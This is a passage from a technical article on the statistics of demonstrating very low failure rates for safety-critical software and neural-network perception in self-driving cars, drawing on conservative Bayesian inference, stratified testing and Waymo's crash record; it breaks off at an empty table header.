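They conclude that engineers might build a system that meets the 10⁻⁹ failure rate, but could not know this until it had been in use for a very long time.

### No fixed limit

Later writers often credited the 1993 paper with a numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never set one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence that developers can collect about it, and what engineers know about similar systems. (The 1993 paper did quote a British nuclear guideline that never assumes better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, which may have caused the confusion.)

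They also note that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then about the reliability of the test equipment and of the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. For a perception network, the oracle is usually a set of labels. A developer who simulates a billion frames has perfect labels but must show that the simulation is realistic. Using a billion real frames avoids that problem, but millions of the labels may be wrong.

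Some engineers reject the approach altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software does not fail at random, since the same program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016, completes about 35,000 hours without failing, and then fails on 29 February 2020. Standards also disagree. An annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists 3 billion failure-free hours for its highest integrity level, while the aviation software standard DO-178C does not accept such failure rates.

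The leap-day example is a good warning, but it does not refute the formula. Although the program is deterministic, chance can still decide which inputs it receives. The formula assumes that the test draws its inputs at random from all the inputs the program will receive in use, and four consecutive years that stop just before a leap day are not a random sample of days. The same argument applies to a neural network, provided that its test inputs are a random sample of the inputs it will receive in use.

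### Three ways to break the formula

Test images are rarely a random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) point out in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that most image collections are quota samples. Their creators choose some categories and fill each one with whatever images they can find. Quotas control only the chosen categories, so the images within each can still be unusually sunny, well framed or easy to obtain.

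A small mismatch between test data and operating conditions can hide a large problem. Suppose 1% of a car's pedestrian encounters happen at night in heavy rain, and the detector fails in 5% of those and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If only 0.01% of the test encounters happen in those conditions, a test of 30,000 contains about three of them, and the detector has an 86% chance of passing without a failure. The developers would then claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is five times that.

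Some systems can be tested on a random sample of the data they will meet, so Goldman and Tsotsos's conclusion that larger datasets will not help and that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation is too strong for them. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its images change little from year to year. Similarly, a fleet that records at random moments gets a fair sample of its own driving, although not of driving in another city. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) instead models how likely each condition is and draws test cases from the model. It notes that existing test cases often do not follow this distribution. The result depends on whether the model assigns the right probabilities to rare combinations of conditions.

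The formula also no longer applies if the model changes after the test. Daniels and Tudor stress that the claim covers only the tested version, on the same hardware. Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so a version that handles low sun better may handle rain worse. In Kalra and Paddock's example, the fleet would have to keep the same software for 12.5 years.

Perception developers can run a new network on old recordings in a few hours. But reusing the recordings makes them less independent of development, and the recordings cannot show how the scene would have changed if the new network had made the car brake earlier.

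Correlation between samples is easy to overlook because the sample looks so large. Suppose a test has n frames from drives of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between failures in any two frames of the same drive. For estimating an average failure rate, the frames are worth only as much as this number of independent frames:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 100,000 frames from 1,000 drives of 100 frames each, with ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 100,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 1,980. If the detector never failed on these frames, the developers could claim a failure rate below about 0.15%. They could claim a rate below 0.003% if all 100,000 frames were independent.

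Longer drives barely increase the effective size of the test. With 200 frames per drive, the test has 200,000 frames but an effective size of only 1,990. Doubling the number of drives instead would double the effective size to 3,960.

Developers also cannot estimate ρ from a test in which nothing failed. Counting each drive as one sample is safer. A thousand independent drives without a failure support the claim that fewer than 0.3% of drives contain a failure, and if the drives are equally long, the failure rate per frame must be below 0.3% too. Patel and Jung counted whole recordings for this reason, but the 150 recordings in nuScenes's validation set could not support a limit below about 2% even if none contained a failure. Drives can also be correlated, for example if they all happened in the same week of good weather.

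### Can theory certify the training data?

Test data are expensive, so it would help if developers could derive an upper limit on the failure rate from the training data. The aviation regulator EASA would like this too. Its *The research objectives and expected outcome*, which describes the MLEAP research project, lists guarantees on how well models generalise among the results it wants.

Such guarantees exist, and the simplest is an extension of the zero-failure bound. For a network that makes no errors on its training data, the union bound multiplies the probability of a lucky result by the number of networks that training could have produced. If it takes b bits to describe a network, there are at most 2ᵇ of them, and the condition becomes

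2ᵇ × (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, or n ≥ (0.69b − ln(α)) ÷ p approximately

The original bound is the case b = 0, in which the network was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Each additional bit requires 0.69/p more examples, or about 6,900 for a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000. A small network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits to describe, so at that limit it would need about 220 billion independent training examples, all classified correctly, compared with 30,000 examples in a separate test set. With a more realistic 50,000 training images, the formula cannot rule out that the network fails on practically every new image.

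Theorists call a bound like this vacuous, and much recent work is aimed at tighter bounds. PAC-Bayes bounds assign each possible network a weight before training, with more weight on simpler ones, so the penalty is small if training ends at a network that is easy to describe. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this method to large language models. Developers start from a pretrained model, so only the changes made by further training need to be described. A tight bound then requires encoding those changes in very few parameters.

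A "non-vacuous" bound is only one that is better than a trivial bound. Even if developers could describe all the changes to the pretrained model in 1,000 bytes, the simple formula would still require about 55 million independent examples for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The pretrained model also must not have been trained on those examples. The guarantee covers only the compressed network, so developers would have to use that network in the car.

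Compression also introduces errors that raise the bound. *Position* (2025), which argues that many measures of generalisation are fragile, examined a leading compression bound and found that most of its value came from errors caused by rounding the parameters, and little from the term for the network's complexity. That term also stayed almost flat as the training set grew, although more data should make learning easier. A bound that begins with a sizeable error rate cannot support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

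These bounds may still help researchers understand why large networks generalise, but a separate test set is far more efficient for certification. It needs no stronger assumptions, because the bounds also require independent examples from the distribution the system will meet in use.

### Extrapolating a learning curve

A learning curve plots a network's error rate against the amount of training data. In a hypothetical example, the error rate is 4% with 10,000 training images, 2% with 40,000 and 1% with 160,000. The error rate halves each time the data quadruple, so if that trend continued, reaching 0.01% would take 1.6 billion images.

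Suppose that 0.05% of operational inputs are of a kind the data collection never captures, and that the network always fails on them. The error rates might then be 3.85%, 1.95% and 1%. Nobody could distinguish these rates from the first three with a test set of 10,000 images, because the margins of error at 3.85% and 1.95% are about 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points. But on this second curve the error rate never falls below 0.05%, five times the target, however many images the developers add.

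Butler and Finelli made the same point about software reliability models in 1991. Experiments showing that a model is accurate at moderate failure rates give little reason to trust it at very low ones. To check the predicted rate of 1 in 10,000, the developers would still need 30,000 failure-free encounters, so the curve does not reduce the testing required. The curve is more useful for judging whether more data is likely to be worth collecting.

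### Rates for a component and for the whole system

The most extreme targets apply to whole systems, and a component may need a very different rate. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a target for road vehicles of no more than 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so if every wrong frame caused a failure, the detector could be wrong in no more than about 3 in 10 trillion frames. Butler and Finelli make the same conversion for a flight control system with ten inputs a second, where a limit of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight becomes 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

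Hawkins's stop-sign requirement, by contrast, allows the detector to miss 5% of frames, more than 100 billion times as many, because the car sees each sign in many frames. Goldman and Tsotsos write that a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car that may fail only once in 10⁹. That follows only if both rates use the same unit and every misclassified image makes the car fail.

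A limit of 5% per frame is easy to test, since 59 independent frames without a miss would support it. But the claim about the whole car depends on how often misses occur together, in successive frames or in different sensors. Splitting the car's target failure rate between components reduces the testing needed only if developers can show how often that happens.

Butler and Finelli illustrate the danger with three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failures. Developers who took this as proof of independence would claim a system failure rate about 300 times too low.

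## Splitting a claim to reduce the testing it needs

A car can fail to brake for a pedestrian only when a pedestrian is there. Developers can use this to split one claim about very rare failures into two claims about more common events:

rate of hazardous behaviour = frequency of the trigger × probability of failure given the trigger

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues proposed this method in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020). For example, if a car meets at most one object every 100 kilometres and misses at most 1 in 1,000 of them, it has at most 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the method is now in Annex C of ISO 21448. ISO labels that annex "informative", which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

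Each factor has its own upper bound, and each bound has some chance, α₁ or α₂, of being too low. The product of the bounds can be too low only if at least one of them is, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most α₁ + α₂. Developers who want 95% confidence overall can therefore allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being too low. The datasets used to bound the two factors can come from different sources.

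The same arithmetic gave the pass mark for low sun. Dividing a failure budget by the exposure to low sun gave a permissible failure rate of 1 in 100. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) likewise describes acceptance criteria that limit the probability of hazardous behaviour in a set of scenarios, given the exposure to those scenarios.

### Where the saving comes from

Splitting a claim does not in itself save any testing. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ failures per kilometre, and the trigger, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, occurs once every 1,000 kilometres. The car may then fail in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, and about 30,000 encounters without a failure would support that with 95% confidence. The car would have to cover 30 million kilometres of ordinary driving to meet that many, and covering that distance without a failure would support the original limit directly.

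The saving comes from collecting encounters faster than they occur on the road. A team that can stage 20 encounters an hour on a test track needs 1,500 hours to collect 30,000, whereas driving 30 million kilometres at 50 km/h takes 600,000 hours.

The developers also have to measure how often the trigger occurs. If they count 100 triggers in 100,000 kilometres, they can be 97.5% confident that the true frequency is at most about 1.22 per 1,000 kilometres. The permissible failure probability then falls to about 1 in 12,200. With the remaining 2.5% risk of error, they need about 45,000 encounters instead of 30,000, which is still far less work than the direct test.

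The trigger can also be an event inside the software. An emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after it has wrongly predicted a collision, and it may make many such predictions for each one that leads to braking. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method that counts the wrong predictions in new driving and estimates from older recordings how often they lead to braking. This works only if the older recordings produce the same kinds of wrong prediction as the new driving, and there is no established method for showing that they do.

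Staged encounters have a similar weakness. If every staged pedestrian is an adult in dry weather, the failure rate on the track may be much lower than on the road, and multiplying it by an accurate frequency will not correct that. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) rates test tracks and simulation as suitable for estimating the probability of failure given a trigger, but not how often the trigger occurs. Its table also rates ordinary traffic data as unsuitable for estimating that frequency, presumably because such data seldom record details like ice on the roof of a lorry. Developers may therefore have to measure the frequency with their own sensors.

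Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the frequency of a scenario also depends on the driving system. If an automated car leaves longer gaps than human drivers do, for example, other drivers may cut in front of it more often, so a frequency taken from human driving would be too low.

Finally, each trigger needs its own product, and the total rate is the sum of these products. The calculated total omits any trigger that nobody has listed, so it may be far below the real rate.

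### From harm back to behaviour

Annex C also splits the step from hazardous behaviour to harm. Needless braking injures someone only if another vehicle is close behind, its driver cannot avoid a collision, and the collision is severe enough. If the probabilities of these three conditions are 1 in 5, 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, one needless braking in 100 causes an injury. A limit of 10⁻⁸ injuries per kilometre then allows 10⁻⁶ needless brakings per kilometre, which takes a hundredth as much driving to test as the injury limit would. Betschinske and colleagues note that this calculation includes no confidence levels for the three probabilities. If the real chance of injury were 1 in 50, the limit on needless braking would be twice as high as it should be.

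Putze objects that the standard's formula follows a single chain of events. In one of her examples, a lorry ahead has sheets of ice on its roof. The car does not recognise the danger and stays too close, so falling ice may hit it. If the car swerves to avoid the ice, it may hit a vehicle in the next lane or roll over. Putze therefore adds up the probabilities over all combinations of trigger, hazardous behaviour and circumstances, so that the total includes every route to harm.

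### Adding up situations

A detector's failure rate usually varies between situations, such as the cells of a coverage grid. If the situations do not overlap and together include every encounter, developers can calculate a stratified estimate:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of encounters in a situation × failure rate in that situation)

This is how developers can convert results from a deliberately hard test set into an operational rate. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, warn that it is difficult to extrapolate test results to an entire operational domain. They recommend adding inputs that are likely to make the network fail, but offer no method for the extrapolation. Their stop-sign network missed 3.33% of signs in the original test images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. An equal mix of the two would give a miss rate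 of 18%. If 2% of real encounters happen in snow, and the artificial snow is as difficult as real snow, the stratified estimate is

0.98 × 3.33% + 0.02 × 32.6% = 3.9%

Some hard tests cannot be given a weight in this sum because nobody knows how often images like theirs occur on the road, if they ever do. In one such test, Sahu and Carlan altered images to produce patterns of activity inside the network that the original test images had not produced. The network missed 98.33% of the signs in the altered images.

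Weighting corrects only the mix of situations. Within each situation, the test images must still be a fair sample. Images chosen because an earlier version of the network failed on them don't meet this requirement.

To get an upper bound on the overall failure rate, developers multiply each situation's share of encounters by the upper bound on its failure rate and add the results. The chances that the bounds are too low also add, so with two situations, a 2.5% chance for each keeps the total to at most 5%. If 1% of a car's encounters are at night in heavy rain and the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 encounters overall, developers could show with 95% confidence that the car meets the limit by testing it in 40,000 ordinary encounters and 4,300 at night in heavy rain, all without a failure.

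A single random sample of 30,000 encounters would support the same limit, and only about 300 of them would be in rain at night. The stratified test is longer, but its result no longer depends on the test having the same share of rainy-night encounters as the road. The result still depends on that share being 1% on the road, so the developers should use an upper bound if the share is uncertain.

The amount of testing needed rises quickly with the number of situations. With ten equally common situations, the same method requires about 530,000 encounters without a failure, because it assumes that every situation could be at its worst at once.

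### CUBICS and the detector in fog

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, avoid that assumption by keeping a probability distribution for the failure rate in each situation and combining the distributions. The method updates each situation's distribution as new results arrive. If there is an 80% chance that a failure happened in rain, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

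They tested a detector on validation images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The table gives some of their results for people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimate for fog is slightly higher than the raw 22.7% because the calculation for each situation starts from a neutral assumption, equivalent to one imaginary person found and one missed. Herd and colleagues treat fog as needing more testing or a restriction on use. The weakness is probably real, because a detector that found 65% of people would do this badly on 22 independent cases less than once in 10,000 attempts. But several of the 22 people may be in the same image, so the cases may not be independent.

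When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, the overall estimate was again 65.3%, probably because the share of each situation came from the same images. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method predicts performance on roads with a different mix of weather. The measure of uncertainty was 21 times higher than for the pooled count, as if there were about 1,150 cases instead of 24,650. That widens the 95% range from about ±0.6 percentage points to about ±2.8.

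The method has several limits, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. A realistic ODD has so many situations that most would contain little evidence. Failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Old results count as much as new ones, even if performance has drifted. Wrong weather labels also blur the differences between conditions. Mislabelling clear-day results as fog made the estimate for fog too optimistic. The combined estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody has defined.

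### Ten ways to cut field testing

Betschinske and colleagues found that nothing could fully replace field testing, and they rated ten ways to reduce it. For each, they asked whether developers can quantify the saving, what threatens its validity, what is still missing before anyone can use it, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They found substantial shortcomings in all ten, but acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement.

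| Way to reduce testing | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|
| Split harm into a chain of conditions | Developers may overlook dependencies between the conditions |
| Split hazardous behaviour into trigger and failure | The failure probability may change with the system |
| Use redundant channels | The channels may share a cause of failure |
| Accept lower confidence | Without a good justification, this may look negligent |
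| Test sequentially | Both hypotheses must be at least as strict as the limit |
| Use Bayesian statistics | There is no standard way to express earlier experience as a starting belief |
| Choose high-yield routes | There is no established correction for unusual routes |
| Analyse extreme values | The measure of a near miss must suit the theory |
| Replay old recordings | No published method shows that they suit new sensors |
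| Test chosen scenarios | There is no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

They found no literature that proposes lowering the confidence level, so they do not formally count it as an approach. Lowering it is tempting because the standard sets no minimum. The standard's example uses 67% confidence, and raising that to 99% multiplies the required test distance by about 4.2. Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6, which matches a starting level of 63%. At 67% confidence, a system exactly at the limit has a one-in-three chance of passing.

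In theory, redundant channels can greatly reduce the testing needed, because developers multiply the channels' small failure probabilities. As with Butler and Finelli's three versions of a program, developers must use data to show that the channels fail independently.

### Sequential tests, near misses and chosen routes

Developers who extend a fixed-length test after too many failures raise the chance of passing a bad system. In sequential testing, testers plan from the start to continue until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. The hypotheses might be that the car brakes needlessly once every million kilometres, which is the limit, or once every 10 million. As results come in, testers compare how likely those results are under each hypothesis.

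With a 5% risk of passing a car at the limit and a 10% risk of failing the better car, a car that never brakes needlessly passes after 3.2 million kilometres, compared with 3.0 million in a fixed test. The advantage over the fixed test is that each needless braking usually adds 2.6 million kilometres to the required distance instead of ending the test. However, the car fails if a second one occurs within the first 2.6 million kilometres.

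This calculation assumes that needless braking happens independently and at a constant average rate, so testing must still start again if the software changes. Betschinske and colleagues also criticise a published version in which the second hypothesis was worse than the limit. That shortened the test but allowed the chance of passing an unacceptable system to exceed the intended level.

Extreme value analysis estimates the collision rate from near misses. Developers choose a measure of closeness, such as the time left before impact, fit a curve to the smallest values and extend it to zero. Suppose the time left is less than 2 seconds in 1 in 100 encounters, less than 1.5 seconds in 1 in 1,000 and less than 1 second in 1 in 10,000. If the frequency keeps falling tenfold with each half second, the estimate is one collision per million encounters.

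Betschinske and colleagues consider this approach very promising. They cite studies by Åsljung and colleagues in which it gave collision rates consistent with accident statistics and needed much less driving than a standard test. The results depended heavily on the measure of closeness, however. The method also assumes that collisions are the most extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. A neural network that fails to detect one kind of pedestrian at all could break that assumption, because the car might keep a comfortable distance in every recorded encounter and then hit the first such pedestrian it met.

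High-yield routes take the car where relevant events are common, such as roads with many construction zones. The raw failure rate on these routes is not the rate in normal use, but developers can correct it by importance sampling, the technique that Liu and colleagues used in simulation. Each result gets a weight:

weight = share of the condition in normal driving ÷ share of the condition in the test

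Suppose construction zones make up 1% of normal driving but 20% of a 10,000-kilometre test. Correcting for this difference gives results from construction zones a weight of 0.05 and results from elsewhere a weight of about 1.24. If the car fails four times in construction zones and once elsewhere, the raw rate is 5 failures per 10,000 kilometres, but the corrected rate is about 1.4. The one failure outside construction zones accounts for most of the corrected rate, so a test that concentrates on construction zones can make the overall estimate depend on very few events.

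Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had combined importance sampling with field tests. To do so, developers would need to know how common each combination of route characteristics, such as layout, traffic and weather, is in both the test and normal driving. They can safely leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive. But if the test route never includes a condition in which the system operates, such as snow, there are no results to weight, and the car has to be tested in that condition separately.

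## Adding prior evidence and the record of deployed fleets

The formula for failure-free testing treats every system alike. A detector whose developers studied its triggering conditions and audited their labels needs just as many test encounters as one that somebody trained in an afternoon. Bayesian inference lets an assessor count the other evidence too. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results:

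odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the results if the rate is acceptable ÷ probability of the results if it is not)

"Confidence" here means the probability that this system's failure rate is below the limit, given the assessor's prior beliefs and the test results. Classical confidence describes only the test procedure.

### How a convenient prior decides the answer

Evidence about design and process might justify a belief such as "I am 90% sure that this car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". But Bayes' theorem requires a full probability distribution over the possible rates, and assessors often supply the missing detail by assuming a distribution that makes the calculation easy.

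Suppose the assessor chooses an exponential curve that fits this belief, with a probability of 0.1 for rates above the target. The same curve gives a probability of 0.1¹⁰⁰ for rates above the human one, which is 100 times higher than the target. The assessor is now practically certain that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, although the car has not driven a mile and nobody offered evidence for anything beyond the original 90%. A long record with many failures would outweigh a bad choice of curve, but safety-critical tests usually produce few failures or none.

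### The worst prior that fits the beliefs

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, rather than a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and CBI finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. Anyone who accepts the stated beliefs and the model of how failures occur should have at least that much confidence.

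Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied CBI to the death rate of self-driving cars. The limit p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developers' target ε is a hundredth of that. Before road testing, the assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets the target. After n miles without a death, the lowest possible confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

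θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior behind this formula contains only two kinds of car. The good cars have exactly the target fatality rate, because any better car would be more likely to pass the test. The bad cars have a rate just above that of human drivers, because much worse ones would probably have killed someone during the test.

| Belief beforehand that the car meets the target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
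|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the formula. The classical figure is 275 million miles, so CBI reduces the driving required only if the assessor already believes the car is more likely than not to be 100 times safer than a human.

With a 90% belief, the road test only has to raise confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of the claim depends on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest drawing that evidence from simulation and from verifying simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. They would start from the share of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out to have no safety faults. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural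 Networks* (2020) points to studies of generalisation bounds as another source, but those bounds are far too weak to support a belief about rates this low.

Safety subsystems are a more promising source of prior evidence, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini warn in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the car it monitors. A monitor that worked well with one driving network may be much less useful with another that gets into different kinds of dangerous situations.

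The argument that the training data are sufficient could also contribute to θ. An assessor has more reason to trust a detector if its developers filled the gaps in their coverage grid and tested for spurious correlations. But no established method converts a coverage figure or a label audit into a probability that the detector meets its target.

The formula can never support a claim stricter than ε, however far the car drives, because the assessor has offered no reason to believe in anything better. A death during the test also greatly increases the miles required. With a 90% belief and one death, the method of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles, whereas the classical calculation requires about 435 million. They assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines can fail. After a death, the worst prior puts the good cars at that floor,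 where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

The formula assumes that each mile is independent of the one before. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out what happens if the assessor doubts this. Its model has two unknowns: the probability x that a test fails, and the probability λ that a test fails when the previous one did. The tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger, as they might when a car drives into a stretch of bad weather.

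In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% sure that a system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The table adds an invented 5% chance that failures cluster.

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% chance of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84.7% |
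| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 67.0% |

Confidence in the last column peaks after about 35,000 tests and then falls, even though no test has failed. The worst prior assigns the 5% to a system that is slightly worse than the limit but passes every test if it passes the first, so further testing cannot expose it. The good system in that prior fails once in 100,000 demands, so it becomes less likely to have passed every test as testing continues. In practice, a suspiciously long run without failures might mean that the test cases are too easy or that the software checking the results overlooks failures.

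The fall happens partly because the assessor claimed so little at the start. After 200,000 successes, many people would suspect that the system is better than 1 in 100,000, but the worst prior does not allow for that. Bishop and colleagues discuss a similar bound that never improves on its starting value, and call the resulting prediction "neither useful nor credible". They propose to keep gathering other evidence, such as verification results, that can justify a stricter starting belief.

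Salako and Zhao also find that confidence levels off rather than collapsing if there is some chance that the system has no faults. This exception suits a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant better than a neural network. A few isolated failures can also help in the long run because they are evidence against clustering, and confidence can then approach certainty with enough further testing.

### Records that omit the type of failure

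Suppose a monitor in an automated car decides whether to allow a planned movement or intervene. It can fail in two ways, by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement. A log may record that the monitor failed but not which type of failure it was, or the type may be hard to establish. For example, after the car has braked, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't.

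*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that treating all failures alike can make an assessor's claim too optimistic, even with CBI. Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. In the paper's example, about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without a failure bring confidence to 95%, and then the monitor fails once. Restoring the 95% takes roughly 10¹⁰ further decisions without a failure if the assessor ignores the type of failure, but about 10¹³ if the assessor takes it into account and assumes that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵.

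If the assessor has set a minimum only for the two types of error together, a single error permanently reduces confidence to zero. The worst-case prior can give good monitors no chance of making the type of error that occurred, so that error rules out every good monitor. The assessor can't see this possibility in a log that doesn't record error types.

These are worst cases, so real claims are not necessarily wrong by a factor of a thousand. When the failure types are unknown, the assessor can stay cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible split and reporting the lowest result. With two failures, the possible splits are two needless interventions, two dangerous omissions, or one of each. Recording each failure's type when it occurs is better, since it leaves only one case to calculate.

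### Carrying evidence into a new setting

Developers who move a car to a new setting often count either all of their earlier evidence or none of it. Zhao and colleagues (2020) extended CBI to new versions and new environments, using beliefs about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a theorem of this kind for a car that stays in one city while the season changes.

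In their example, the assessor is 80% sure in each season that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 for spring and summer. The assessor is also 90% sure that the car is at least as safe then as in autumn and winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. The car has completed 200 scenarios in the new season without a failure. As the number of failure-free scenarios from the old season rises from 0 to 1,000, confidence in the claim rises from 0.844 to about 0.899, then levels off. They estimate that the 1,000 old scenarios are worth about 120 new ones. (With no old scenarios, the formula for a single setting gives 0.827, so their starting figure may be slightly too high. They omit the proof.)

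More winter driving cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse, so the benefit of adding it eventually runs out. Justifying a doubt as low as 10% also takes more than a count of adverse scenarios. A detector might handle rain well but fail in low sun or among crowds of cyclists, so the season with less bad weather could be more dangerous. Arguing from summer to winter is much harder.

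### Growing a fleet in stages

Bishop and colleagues estimate how much longer a fleet can run before the chance of a mishap becomes too high, a more modest goal than showing that a car meets its lifetime target. They call this period the confidence horizon. In the simplest version, the assessor states the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If this is 92%, a period of operation without a mishap supports 95% confidence in a further mishap-free period five times as long. For a fixed fleet, two months without a mishap would therefore support 95% confidence that the next ten months will also be mishap-free.

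The horizon is an amount of driving, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose five vehicles run for two years, which is 120 vehicle-months. The horizon is 600 vehicle-months, enough for those five vehicles to run for ten years. If ten more vehicles join every month, it lasts about ten months. A developer can make it last longer by enlarging the fleet more slowly, adding three vehicles a month at first.

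Most of the confidence again comes from the starting belief, since the clean record only raises it from 92% to 95%. Bishop and colleagues think a probability of zero faults is plausible for a truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, but not for a car on public roads, where they use the method only as an approximation for the early period. A single mishap eliminates this confidence, and so does a software update unless the developers can show that it has not made the car less safe.

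In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) also accept that developers will have to release cars before they can prove them safe. They illustrate this with a campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 million miles of road tests. If an event happens on average once in 100 million miles, there is a 37% chance that the recordings do not contain it and a 90% chance that the road tests don't. Missing such events matters if there is a heavy tail of them.

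Their approach has four parts: as much validation as is practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation, and a strong safety culture. When developers release the car, they must already expect it to be acceptably safe, and feedback then reduces the uncertainty. They must respond to near misses as well as crashes, and may not set a low initial standard on the assumption that updates will fix problems later.

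### Who takes the risk

While a developer gathers this evidence, other road users bear a risk that most of them have not agreed to. Expanding the fleet in stages limits the risk in each period but does little to reduce the total. If there is an 8% chance that the system has a dangerous fault, a fleet that keeps expanding as long as nothing goes wrong has up to an 8% chance of eventually causing a mishap. Because the absence of crashes cannot reveal the fault, the developer may first learn of it when someone is injured.

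The reply is that human drivers also injure people, so delaying driverless cars does harm too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But the dispute is about cars whose exact safety nobody knows, and Koopman and Wagner point out that RAND's 2017 study assumed everyone knew exactly how safe the cars were at release.

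A better rule for expanding the fleet would depend on the safety case as well as the crash count. Before adding vehicles, the developer would check whether the safety case's assumptions have held, for example whether the detector's miss rate in heavy rain matches the test results and whether near misses have the expected causes. This could reveal a faulty assumption before anyone is hurt, although the developer would still miss a fault that doesn't show up in the near misses.

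### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 crashes instead of 58).

Waymo made these comparisons itself, but federal rules require the crash reports, and the company publishes the data behind its calculations. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

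The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, did a separate study, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers read reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The table compares the results by city, with IIHS's in the third column and Waymo's in the fourth.

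| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Injury crashes to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
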